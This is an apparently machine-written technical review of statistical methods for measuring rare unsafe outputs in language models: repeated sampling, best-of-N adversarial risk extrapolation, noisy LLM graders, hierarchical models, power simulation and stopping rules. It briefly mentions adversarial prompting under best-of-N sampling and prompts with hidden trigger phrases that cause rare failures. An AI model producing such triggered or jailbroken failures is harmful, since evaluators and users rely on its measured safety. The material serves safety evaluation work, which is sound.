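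Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, propose measuring how many times a model must answer a prompt to produce an unsafe answer. If the budget runs out first, the count is incomplete, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a trial ends, and statisticians have good methods for such records. They train a predictor of the number of attempts and adjust its predictions so that, for example, about 90% of new prompts need at least the predicted number. The guarantee covers prompts on average, so it can't certify any single prompt. The evaluator also has to allocate the runs before seeing any answers.

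### Ninety prompts run a hundred times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how much repeating prompts reveals about model safety. The study tested four models on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. One evaluation ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. A second ran each prompt 100 times at the same temperature, for 9,000 runs per model.

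With three runs per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 runs, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. For all four models, the share of prompts without any failure was lower than in the shorter evaluation.

Running each prompt more times should reveal more prompts that sometimes fail but barely change the average score, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's study. The extra runs therefore can't explain the change in the averages. Gemma scored 0.978 over three runs. The scoring system gave half credit for answers that neither clearly refused nor caused harm, so Gemma's labels over 100 runs correspond to a score of about 0.88, which is about six standard errors lower. Something else, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two evaluations.

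The definition of failure also changed the comparison considerably.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

A planner has to define failure before choosing the number of runs. A test that requires 298 runs without a harmful answer is much easier to pass than one that also forbids gibberish.

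Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of requests to predict incidents in use, which gives about 5,400 harmful answers from Gemma per 100,000 requests. This prediction is right only if users send the same mix of requests as the test. A set of 90 prompts has a 40% chance of containing no prompts from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

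An evaluator who wants the at-least-once rate for 1,000 attempts at the same request may be able to run only 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from the smaller number of attempts by modeling the failure rates of different requests with a beta distribution, Beta(α, β).

They fit α and β to the number of failures observed for each request. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives the share of requests that have not yet produced a failure after N attempts, and for large N this share is proportional to N^(−α). If R_n is the observed at-least-once rate after n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

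R_N = 1 − (1 − R_n) × (n/N)^α.

For instance, if 75% of requests have produced a failure within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests in 12 settings, which combined three sources of adversarial prompts, two older models and two graders. They ran each request 10,000 times to find the true rates. When the method used samples of 100 attempts to predict results for 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never produce one.

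The study also compared ways of dividing about 800 runs between requests and repeated attempts. The average error was 3.0 points with 80 requests and ten attempts each, 3.5 with 40 requests and 20 attempts each, and 3.4 with 159 requests and five attempts each. (The paper's table gives the totals as about 8,000 runs, but multiplying requests by attempts gives about 800.) One run per prompt can be used to estimate the average failure rate but not the spread of failure rates, so estimating the spread requires some repetition even when new prompts are free.

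The weak point is the lower tail, where requests have failure rates close to zero. A beta distribution assumes that every request has a rate above zero, so the at-least-once rate must approach 100% as N grows. If the model never fails on 20% of requests, the true rate can't exceed 80%. A hundred attempts can't distinguish these cases, because a request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues offer a version with a separate share of requests that never fail, but the planner would still have to estimate that share from the same data.

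The beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 settings. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are worse for safety. In every setting, more than 70% of requests had produced a failure within 1,000 attempts, so the test provides little evidence about models that fail rarely. The test also extended the data only tenfold.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more prompts instead of more attempts. They estimate p_i for each prompt in a small evaluation and convert the ten highest values to scores, −ln(−ln p_i). In theory, the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the team extends that line to predict the highest p_i in a much larger set.

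Forecasts from evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts came within a factor of ten of the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, and the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to have the ten highest scores. The forecasting method also assumes that the highest scores among untested prompts follow the same pattern as those in the evaluation. If a few prompts in a million fail for a separate reason, such as a hidden trigger phrase, the scores of the other prompts can't be used to predict those failures.

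### Rates too low to sample directly

For stricter limits, the number of safe runs grows in inverse proportion to the limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Safe runs needed | Cost at 1 cent per run | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 298 | $3 | $2,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,994 | $30 | $29,940 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,955 | $300 | $299,550 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | $3,000 | $3 million |

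Two methods from October 2026 reduce these numbers by making failures more common during the test and correcting for it afterwards. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) takes the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities and uses it to shift the model until failures are frequent enough to count with few samples. The evaluator then uses the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the shift is undone, and extrapolates to the unshifted model.

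This method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B, using at most about 1,000 graded runs and a cheap ungraded scan. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. A developer who relies on such an estimate should therefore make sure it is at least a factor of three below the limit.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partly written answers, uses the model's internal activity to judge which are likely to end in failure, and uses more of the sampling budget to continue those. It then weights the results to correct for this oversampling. Both methods need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities, which an outside evaluator of a commercial model may not have.

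### When the grader makes mistakes

The tests so far assume that every run has the right label, but a language model often does the grading. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. If θ is the true failure rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of flagged runs as

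flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

If the true failure rate is 0.2% and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, it flags 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998, or about 1.2%, of runs. This is about six times the true failure rate, and only 16% of the flagged runs are real failures.

Such a grader would ruin the 298-run test. The evaluator should expect three or four flags and would have only a 3% chance of seeing none, although the chance of no real failure is 55%. Even a model that never failed would finish without a flag only 5% of the time. People therefore need to review every flagged run, which takes little work when there are only three or four.

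A statistical correction is a poor substitute. Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate,

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for removing the bias from raw scores. At common failure rates it works well. At 0.2%, the estimate comes out negative whenever the grader flags two or fewer of the 298 runs, which happens 31% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero, which would make B look perfect.

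The correction also needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. If the correction assumes 99% but the true value is 98.8%, a failure rate of 0.2% is estimated as 0.4%. Measuring a specificity of 99% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 9,900 human-labeled safe answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 94 negative examples for its own grader, which was enough for the much more common events it studied.

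*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of grader error rates to compare two models can reverse their ranking if the grader is more accurate on one than on the other. Suppose A and B both fail on 0.2% of runs, but B's style leads the grader to flag 2% of its safe answers instead of 1%. If the correction assumes 1% for both models, B appears to fail on 1.3% of runs.

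Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting graders with a random subset of answers that people have labelled, and warns that high agreement between grader and people doesn't make raw scores safe to use in statistical tests. A small random subset helps little when failures are rare. One of Arawjo's examples uses 25 human labels, but at a failure rate of 0.2%, 25 random answers would include a real failure only 5% of the time.

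Reviewing the flagged runs doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, describes a batch in which the grader flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't account for any of them, because it starts from the number of flags, which was zero. The evaluator can plan for missed failures by setting a lower limit on the confirmed failure rate. If the grader catches 95% of failures, showing a true rate below 1% means showing a confirmed rate below 0.95%, which takes 313 runs without a confirmed failure instead of 298. If the grader catches 50%, it takes about 600 runs, and if it catches 20%, roughly the figure in *Catching One in Five*, it takes about 1,500.

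The evaluator needs known failures to estimate the grader's sensitivity, and the new evaluation will supply almost none. Failures from earlier or deliberately weakened models can be used instead if they resemble those that B would produce. If the grader catches 95 out of 100, a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval for its sensitivity from about 89% to 98%. Planning for the lower end raises the requirement to about 335 runs, which is a small burden compared with the risk of relying on a grader that misses four out of five failures.

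## Computing power by simulation with a hierarchical model

Clustered failures, uncertain noise and an imperfect grader each require a separate correction to the power formula. When an evaluation has several of these problems, there may be no usable formula, but the planner can still estimate power by simulation. A program generates thousands of artificial evaluations, analyses each one exactly as the evaluator will analyse the real one, and counts how many reach their aim.

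### When the formulas stop working

The power formula's normal approximation is poor when there are few failures. With 50 prompts, the formula gives the running example 20% power, but the exact McNemar test has only about 6%. The exact test can't reach significance when the models disagree on five or fewer prompts, even if every disagreement favours B, and 59% of 50-prompt evaluations would have that few. With 314 prompts, the exact test has about 75% power, much closer to the formula's 80%.

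These two cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. Other common features of safety evaluations make that impractical:

- **Several harm categories.** If the 314 prompts cover ten categories, each has about 31, and the power to detect a 5-point difference within one category is 14%. An analysis that shares information between categories can do better, but no simple formula gives its power.
- **More than two models.** The probability of getting a whole ranking right depends on all the pairs at once.
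- **Graded scores.** CAREBench's graders use a five-point scale, and the step from 1 to 2 may matter more than the step from 3 to 4.
- **Measures that are not averages.** One example is the probability of at least one failure in 16 attempts.

Żatuchin (2026) used simulation in *The Dice Roll Method* to plan audits of the brands that chatbots recommend, with a count of brands as the outcome. Five runs in each cell of the design gave only 15% to 19% power to detect a large difference within a cell. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs.

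### A model for categories, prompts and repetitions

To simulate an evaluation, the planner needs a statistical model of how failures arise. A hierarchical model has a separate layer for each source of variation. Let y be the number of failures in K answers by model m to prompt i, which belongs to category j:

y_mi ~ Binomial(K, p_mi)

ln( p_mi / (1 − p_mi) ) = μ + a_m + c_j + d_mj + u_i + v_mi

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of failure. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 5% has −2.9. Using log-odds keeps every failure rate between 0 and 100%. It also means that the same change in log-odds is a smaller change in percentage points when failures are rare. For example, the change that lowers a 10% rate to 5% would lower a 1% rate to about 0.5%.

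The terms on the right side have these meanings:

- μ is the overall level of failure.
- a_m is the model effect, which shows how much more or less often model m fails.
- c_j is the category effect, and d_mj allows a model to be unusually good or bad in one category.
- u_i is the prompt effect, which all models share. A paired comparison removes most of it.
- v_mi is a particular model's difficulty with a particular prompt. It is the main source of the between-prompt variance ω² in a paired comparison.

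K in the first line is the number of times each prompt is run. If K is 1, the data can't separate v_mi from the ordinary randomness of answers, so the evaluator has to leave v_mi out of the model or repeat some prompts. For graded scores, the evaluator replaces the binomial line with a model for ordered grades and can keep the rest.

Agent evaluations may need another layer in the hierarchical model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance. This separates noise in an agent's execution from real differences between tasks, and gives uncertainty estimates for the average pass rate, the probability of at least one success in k attempts and the probability of k successes in a row.

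The correct way to get an average failure rate from log-odds is to calculate the failure rate for each prompt first and then average the rates. For Model A, an average failure rate of 10% with a variance of 0.04 between prompts corresponds to log-odds with a mean of about −4.45 and a standard deviation of about 3. The median prompt then fails on only about 1% of runs, and a minority of prompts with much higher failure rates raises the average to 10%. An evaluator who converted the average log-odds back into a rate would report about 1%.

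### How partial pooling works

Suppose A fails on 10% of prompts overall but on 6 of the 30 prompts about fraud. The evaluator could report 20% for fraud, ignoring the other categories, or 10% for every category, ignoring the differences between them. A hierarchical model gives a compromise called partial pooling. It treats the category effects as draws from a common distribution, usually normal, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

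The arithmetic is the same as for shrinking a pilot result towards the average of earlier updates. If true failure rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 30 prompts give a standard error of 5.5 points, then the fraud result gets a weight of

4² / (4² + 5.5²) = 0.35,

and the estimate is 10 + 0.35 × 10, or about 13.5%. If the evaluator had observed the same 20% on 300 prompts, the weight would be 0.84 and the estimate 18.4%.

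In the 30-prompt case, the other categories contribute about as much information as 56 extra fraud prompts. This makes the fraud estimate more precise, but it can also hide a dangerous category. If A's safety training did not cover fraud at all and the true rate is 20%, the pooled estimate will average about 13.5%. A planner who wants to detect such exceptions should simulate evaluations that contain one and check how often the analysis detects it. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal would shrink the estimates for extreme categories less.

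### The simulation, step by step

The procedure below extends the five steps that *Goals, Power, and Sample Size* takes from Kruschke. Suppose the aim is to show that B is safer than A.

1. Draw one set of true values from the design prior: the overall level, the difference between the models, the category effects and the spread of the prompt effects.
2. Simulate a study of size (n, K). Draw n prompts, calculate each model's failure rate on each prompt, and generate K answers per model. If a language model will grade the real answers, add its errors here.
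3. Fit the analysis model, with the analysis prior, to the simulated answers.
4. Record whether the study met its aim, for example whether the posterior probability that B has the lower average failure rate is at least 97.5%.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times. The share of studies that met the aim estimates the assurance of this design.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for other values of n and K. Of the designs that reach the target, choose the cheapest.

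If step 1 uses the same true values every time, the result is ordinary power instead of assurance. The planner should also run the procedure with two equally safe models to estimate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of "successes" in those runs. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, sets requirements for both rates and uses the smallest sample that meets them.

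The running example's design prior, N(0.05, 0.03²), is in percentage points, so the planner has to translate it into log-odds. To check the translation, the planner can draw a few thousand pairs of models and confirm that the differences in their failure rates average about 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. Unlike the normal prior, the log-odds version can't produce improvements larger than A's own failure rate.

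*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used a simulation of this kind, with fixed effect sizes, to plan tests of how the layout of an instruction file affects a coding agent. Each condition had 50 runs. The simulated power to detect a 15-point shift was at least 98% for all four features of the file. For a 10-point shift, it was 99% for two features, 82% for the third and 70% for the fourth, file size, so the simulation revealed a weak comparison before the study ran. The paper attributes the low power for file size to a test with three degrees of freedom (roughly, three separate differences tested at once), but that can't be the whole explanation, because the test for an instruction's position had four degrees of freedom and 99% power.

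### Simulation error and computing time

The estimated assurance is itself a share of successes in a sample, so it has a standard error. With 1,000 simulated studies and an assurance of 80%, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. With 100 simulated studies it would be 4 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.4.

An error of 1.3 points matters because assurance rises slowly with the number of prompts. In the running example, the formula gives an assurance of 77.5% with about 600 prompts, 80% with 733 and 82.5% with about 930. With a thousand simulated studies, a planner can barely distinguish 77.5% or 82.5% from 80%. A planner who tries one size after another and stops at the first estimate above 80% will also tend to stop too early, because a size that is too small may get a high estimate by chance. It is better to fit a smooth curve to all the estimates and then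 check the chosen size with a fresh set of simulations.

Choosing the first sample size that reaches the target power can mislead even without simulation error. *Goals, Power, and Sample Size* calculates the exact power to show that a success rate of about 75% differs from 50%. Power is 78% with 27 observations, 71% with 29 and 80.1% with 30, so a search for 80% power stops at 30. With 31 observations, power falls back to about 77%. Wilson and Farrow found the same sawtooth pattern in reliability tests.

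Computing time can be a greater obstacle. The usual way to fit a hierarchical model is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of samples from the posterior. If one fit takes 30 seconds, testing 20 designs with 1,000 simulated studies each takes almost a week on a single processor. Aloufi and colleagues, who used assurance to replan the stroke trial, found MCMC almost prohibitively slow for large trials with yes-or-no outcomes, so they used integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA), which replaces most of the sampling with direct calculation.

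Several other methods save time:

- Bowyer and colleagues draw possible values from the prior and weight each by how well it predicts the data. Their slowest analysis took 0.2 seconds, so 20,000 fits would take a little over an hour. This works well only for models with few unknowns.
- Hagar and Stevens (2023), in *Fast Power Curve Approximation for Posterior Analyses*, simulate only the part of the distribution of results that matters at each sample size. Their method is orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation, but it assumes enough data for the posterior to be roughly normal, which is doubtful when failures are rare.
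- *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (2026), written for clinical prediction models, fits a flexible curve to the results so far and uses it to choose the next size to try. It needed fewer simulated evaluations than established tools, but its recommendations for future work include better handling of power curves that rise and fall.

A planner can also use a quick approximation to rule out most designs and keep the full analysis for the last few.

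### Planning with the interval that the analysis will use

Step 3 requires the planned analysis because different intervals computed from the same data can lead to different conclusions. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, which gave the 92.5% coverage for nominal 95% intervals at 100 questions, show how much common intervals differ. The team drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial benchmarks of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

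The usual formula did even worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of their stated coverage. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, was wider than necessary. Beta and Wilson intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every benchmark size.

The result for Beta intervals was partly guaranteed, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Beta analysis uses as its prior. A correctly calculated credible interval then has the right coverage on average. Their tests with mismatched priors are more informative. When the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, but their coverage improved quickly with more data.

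Coverage averaged over all rates is a poor guide to coverage when failures are rare. The most extreme rate that Bowyer and colleagues tested separately was a 95% success rate, or a 5% failure rate. An exact calculation for a 1% failure rate and 100 independent runs shows that the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such evaluations have no failures and produce an interval of zero width. The Beta and Wilson intervals both contain it 92% of the time, still below the intended 95%.

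Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions. The usual formula failed again, even with a correction for the grouping, and only the intervals from a hierarchical Bayesian model achieved their stated coverage at every sample size. When two models answered the same questions, the Bayesian intervals again did best in small samples.

The choice of interval can affect power as much as the number of prompts does. The table shows four rules applied to the running example with 314 prompts and a true difference of 5 points.

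| Rule for announcing that B is safer | Power |
|---|---|
| The paired 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | 80% |
| The exact McNemar test is significant | about 75% |
| A 95% interval that ignores the pairing excludes zero | 69% |
| The two models' separate 95% intervals do not overlap | 34% |

If a planner chooses a sample size for 80% power under the first rule but the evaluator applies the last, the actual power is 34%. The last rule is common because readers compare error bars by eye. Luettgau and colleagues use it in HiBayES, AISI's framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical models. They also treat two models as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other, which is more likely when one model has had too little testing. An evaluator can instead compute the probability that B is safer directly from the hierarchical model's posterior samples, which makes better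 use of the data than comparing intervals.

### Hierarchical models on real evaluations

The HiBayES package analyses logs from Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues include ready-made models and checks with it. A planner could fit the same models to simulated results.

The first example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its success rate was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all items would be about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as halfway between the two domains' success rates.

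Luettgau and colleagues call the simple average an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on how much each domain should count. A safety evaluator also has to choose how much weight to give each harm category, and should do so before the simulation because the weights change the quantity that the study estimates.

They also warn that conventional error bars are much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals. However, they compare error bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones. With thousands of items in each group, partial pooling has little effect on the group results.

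Luettgau and colleagues' example with agents shows more clearly what a hierarchical model can add. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, about ten times at each level of reasoning effort, for 11,650 results. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared two statistical models, both with effects for the language model, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort. In the binomial version, these effects fully determined the success rate. The beta-binomial version let the rate for each combination vary around the predicted value, and it scored substantially better on a standard estimate of how well a model predicts new data.

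The running example has the same pattern, since the model nearly always responds safely to most prompts but often fails on a few. A planner who simulated such an evaluation without this extra variation would underestimate ω² and choose too few prompts.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap that resampled single items gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

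That stability is useful, but it doesn't prove accuracy. Priors and partial pooling keep estimates stable when data are scarce, even if the estimates are wrong. Tests with known true values, like those of Bowyer and colleagues, are better evidence about accuracy.

In a NIST study of 22 language models, Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the model above, to results from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave similar estimates of average scores on the wider population of questions to those from simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. An evaluator who uses a mixed model may therefore need fewer prompts, but only if its additional assumptions hold.

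Their results are also relevant to choosing K. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Performance varied more between questions on the table task, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on the fallacy task. Repetitions would therefore reduce noise more on the fallacy task, and a planner with pilot data on harm categories could choose a different K for each category.

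On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Human ratings of how tricky a harmful request is may likewise explain little of the variation between prompts.

### Checking the model on simulated data

A hierarchical model has many priors, and some that look harmless on the log-odds scale have strong effects. Luettgau and colleagues give the overall level a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This puts 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for the capability benchmarks they studied. In a test for rare failures, the same prior would put a probability of only about two in a million on a typical rate below 1%.

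A very wide prior isn't neutral either. With a standard deviation of 10, it puts about 65% of the probability on rates below 1% or above 99%. The analysis would start with a 32% probability that the rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior on the rate.

To catch such problems, Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the priors alone and sees whether they are plausible. For Models A and B, the simulated failure rates should mostly be low, and most prompts should almost never fail. The prior for the spread between prompts also needs checking. In the GAIA models, the prior for the spread of task effects puts 95% of its probability below about 1, but Model A's prompts have a spread of about 3. With hundreds of prompts the data would outweigh this prior, but with 20 or 30 the analysis could understate the differences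 between prompts and give intervals that are too narrow.

Next, the planner checks whether the analysis recovers known values. If the simulation draws its true values from the analysis prior, 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them. A much lower share points to an error in the code or a failure of the fitting method. Luettgau and colleagues list warning signs of a failed fit, such as separate chains of samples that don't agree with one another. Nobody can inspect thousands of simulated fits by eye, so the planner needs automatic limits for these signs and a rule for fits that fail. Counting failed fits as unsuccessful studies is safer than dropping them, which would bias the estimated power if the fitting fails mostly on certain kinds of data, such as evaluations with hardly any failures.

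This check can't reveal a wrong model, because the same assumptions generate and analyse the data. To test for that, the planner has to generate data that break the assumptions:

- Some prompts never cause a failure, however often the model answers them.
- Ten prompts come from one template, but the analysis treats them as independent.
- One harm category is far more dangerous than the rest.
- The two models' failure rates are less correlated across prompts than the pilot suggested.

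If coverage or power drops sharply in one of these cases, the planner can change the analysis, add prompts or report the weakness with the plan. Repeating the simulation under two or three analysis priors shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

Simulated data also need clear labels. Żatuchin corrected the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* because a later step in the analysis notebook had replaced the real study files with synthetic data, and some of the published results came from those data. Żatuchin also withdrew the paper's fixed recommendations for the number of runs. In the corrected analysis, five runs per question gave a reliability of 0.96 (out of 1) across 250 distinct questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of a single question.

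## Fixed sample sizes and stopping rules

Every plan so far sets n and K before the first run. An evaluator can instead analyse results as they arrive and stop when the estimate is precise enough, which avoids having to guess the noise. For example, the 4-point interval for the difference between Models A and B takes 672 prompts if V is 0.07 and 1,249 if V is 0.13. An evaluator who watches the interval's width will stop near the right number without knowing V.

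### How optstop decides when to stop

Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, AISI's Python package for applying this idea to evaluations run in Inspect. For each prompt, optstop calculates a credible interval for the success rate and stops repeating the prompt once the interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. For a group of prompts, usually one model on one task, it pools the results with a hierarchical model and stops testing the group once the interval for the average is narrow enough. Both use 97% intervals by default. With a threshold of 5 points, the group's score is precise to within about 2.5 points either way.

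The stabilisation rule is a fallback for intervals that narrow too slowly. It fits a straight line through the most recent widths (15 by default) and stops if the slope is almost zero and not getting steeper. The curve always flattens eventually, even while doubling the data would still narrow the interval by 29%, so a flat line doesn't mean that the estimate is precise. Pilditch tested the rule on simulated data with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. The rule removed 75% to 81% of the runs whether the target width was 5 points, 1 point or half a point. An evaluator who stops this way should report the width reached.

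As a further precaution, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the interval must be narrower than 1 point instead of 5. In a simple Beta calculation with a uniform prior and no successes, the 97% interval is narrower than 5 points after only 68 runs, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of never succeeding in that many runs. The factor of five raises the number of runs needed before stopping to 348, similar to the 298 needed for a zero-failure test.

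The extra caution applies near 0% but not near 100%. Pilditch's reason is that rare successes reveal a capability, while rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do the task. Rare failures usually matter most in a safety evaluation, so the evaluator has to score unwanted behaviour as 1 and safe behaviour as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that fails on 0.5% of runs would get no extra caution. For numerical reasons, the package also keeps every prompt's estimated rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so evaluators can't use it to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 400.

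### The nine validation settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 runs, from about 200 prompts repeated ten times. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the benchmarks covered maths, science, general knowledge and writing. Optstop completed every run but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened evaluation with the full one on the same answers.

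| Type of score | Runs removed | Average removed | Average deviation from the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 73% | 0.6 points |
| Grades from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 1.1 points |

Across all nine settings, stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a pooled analysis, the estimated average effect of stopping early was 0.0003, well inside a region of practical equivalence of ±0.02. This is good evidence against a consistent bias, but positive and negative deviations cancel in such an average. Three of the nine settings were inconclusive when analyzed separately.

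The savings are so large partly because ten repetitions were more than the precision target required. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the package would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 runs, or about four per question. Pilditch also drew fixed-size samples with the same numbers of runs, and their averages were within 1.7 points of the score from all the runs for right-or-wrong answers and 0.3 points for continuous scores. A fixed plan of the right size would therefore have worked about as well, but the stopping rule arrived at that size without needing an estimate of the noise in advance.

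A 5-point interval is also coarse for safety work, since Models A and B differ by only 5 points. In another of Pilditch's tests, with three benchmarks of 100 prompts and five repetitions, the share of runs removed fell from 92% to 60% when the threshold was tightened from 20 points to 5.

For graded scores, optstop tracks the most common grade rather than the average. Pilditch replayed each of the three graded settings 15 times with the prompts in different orders, and the final interval contained the full run's average in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays, respectively. An evaluator who wants the average grade should treat the scores as continuous.

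### Intervals that are too narrow

In a separate simulation, Pilditch drew 20, 50 or 100 prompts from a population with a known average success rate and ran each prompt ten times. The nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time when it was between 10% and 90%, and 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%. When the true average was exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it.

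Most of the shortfall seems to come from which average the interval was checked against, though Pilditch attributes it mainly to small samples. The package estimates the average over the prompts it has run, but the simulation checked the interval against the average of the population those prompts came from. In this simulation, differences between prompts added as much variance as the noise in ten answers. An interval that ignores these differences is too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the population average 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

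More prompts would not correct this, and more repetitions would make it worse. With Model A's variances and ten repetitions per prompt, a 97% interval for these exact prompts would contain the wider population's failure rate only 53% of the time. The 100% coverage in Pilditch's replays of the right-or-wrong and continuous settings was measured against the full run on the same prompts, not against the wider population. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the tested prompts should base the stopping rule on an interval that includes between-prompt variance.

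### The test of the caution rule

None of the nine settings triggered the extra caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with up to 2,000 runs. In the condition designed to have a 1% success rate, the simulated data had a rate of 0.65%. Without extra caution, the evaluation stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the simulated rate. With the factor of five, it stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used between 1,590 and 1,920 runs and was only slightly more accurate.

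However, this test applied the extra caution to any estimated rate below 10%, while the package's default limit is 1%. With the default, the evaluation would apparently have stopped after 120 runs, because the estimated rate of 2.7% was above 1%. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour should raise the limit or require a minimum number of runs.

### Choosing which prompt to run next

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, by Kher, Wu and colleagues, presents a method for choosing which prompt to run next, whereas a stopping rule determines when to end an evaluation. The method estimates how many prompts in a fixed list have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%.

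1. Each prompt has a beta distribution for its pass rate. From this, the program calculates γ, the probability that the rate is below the threshold.
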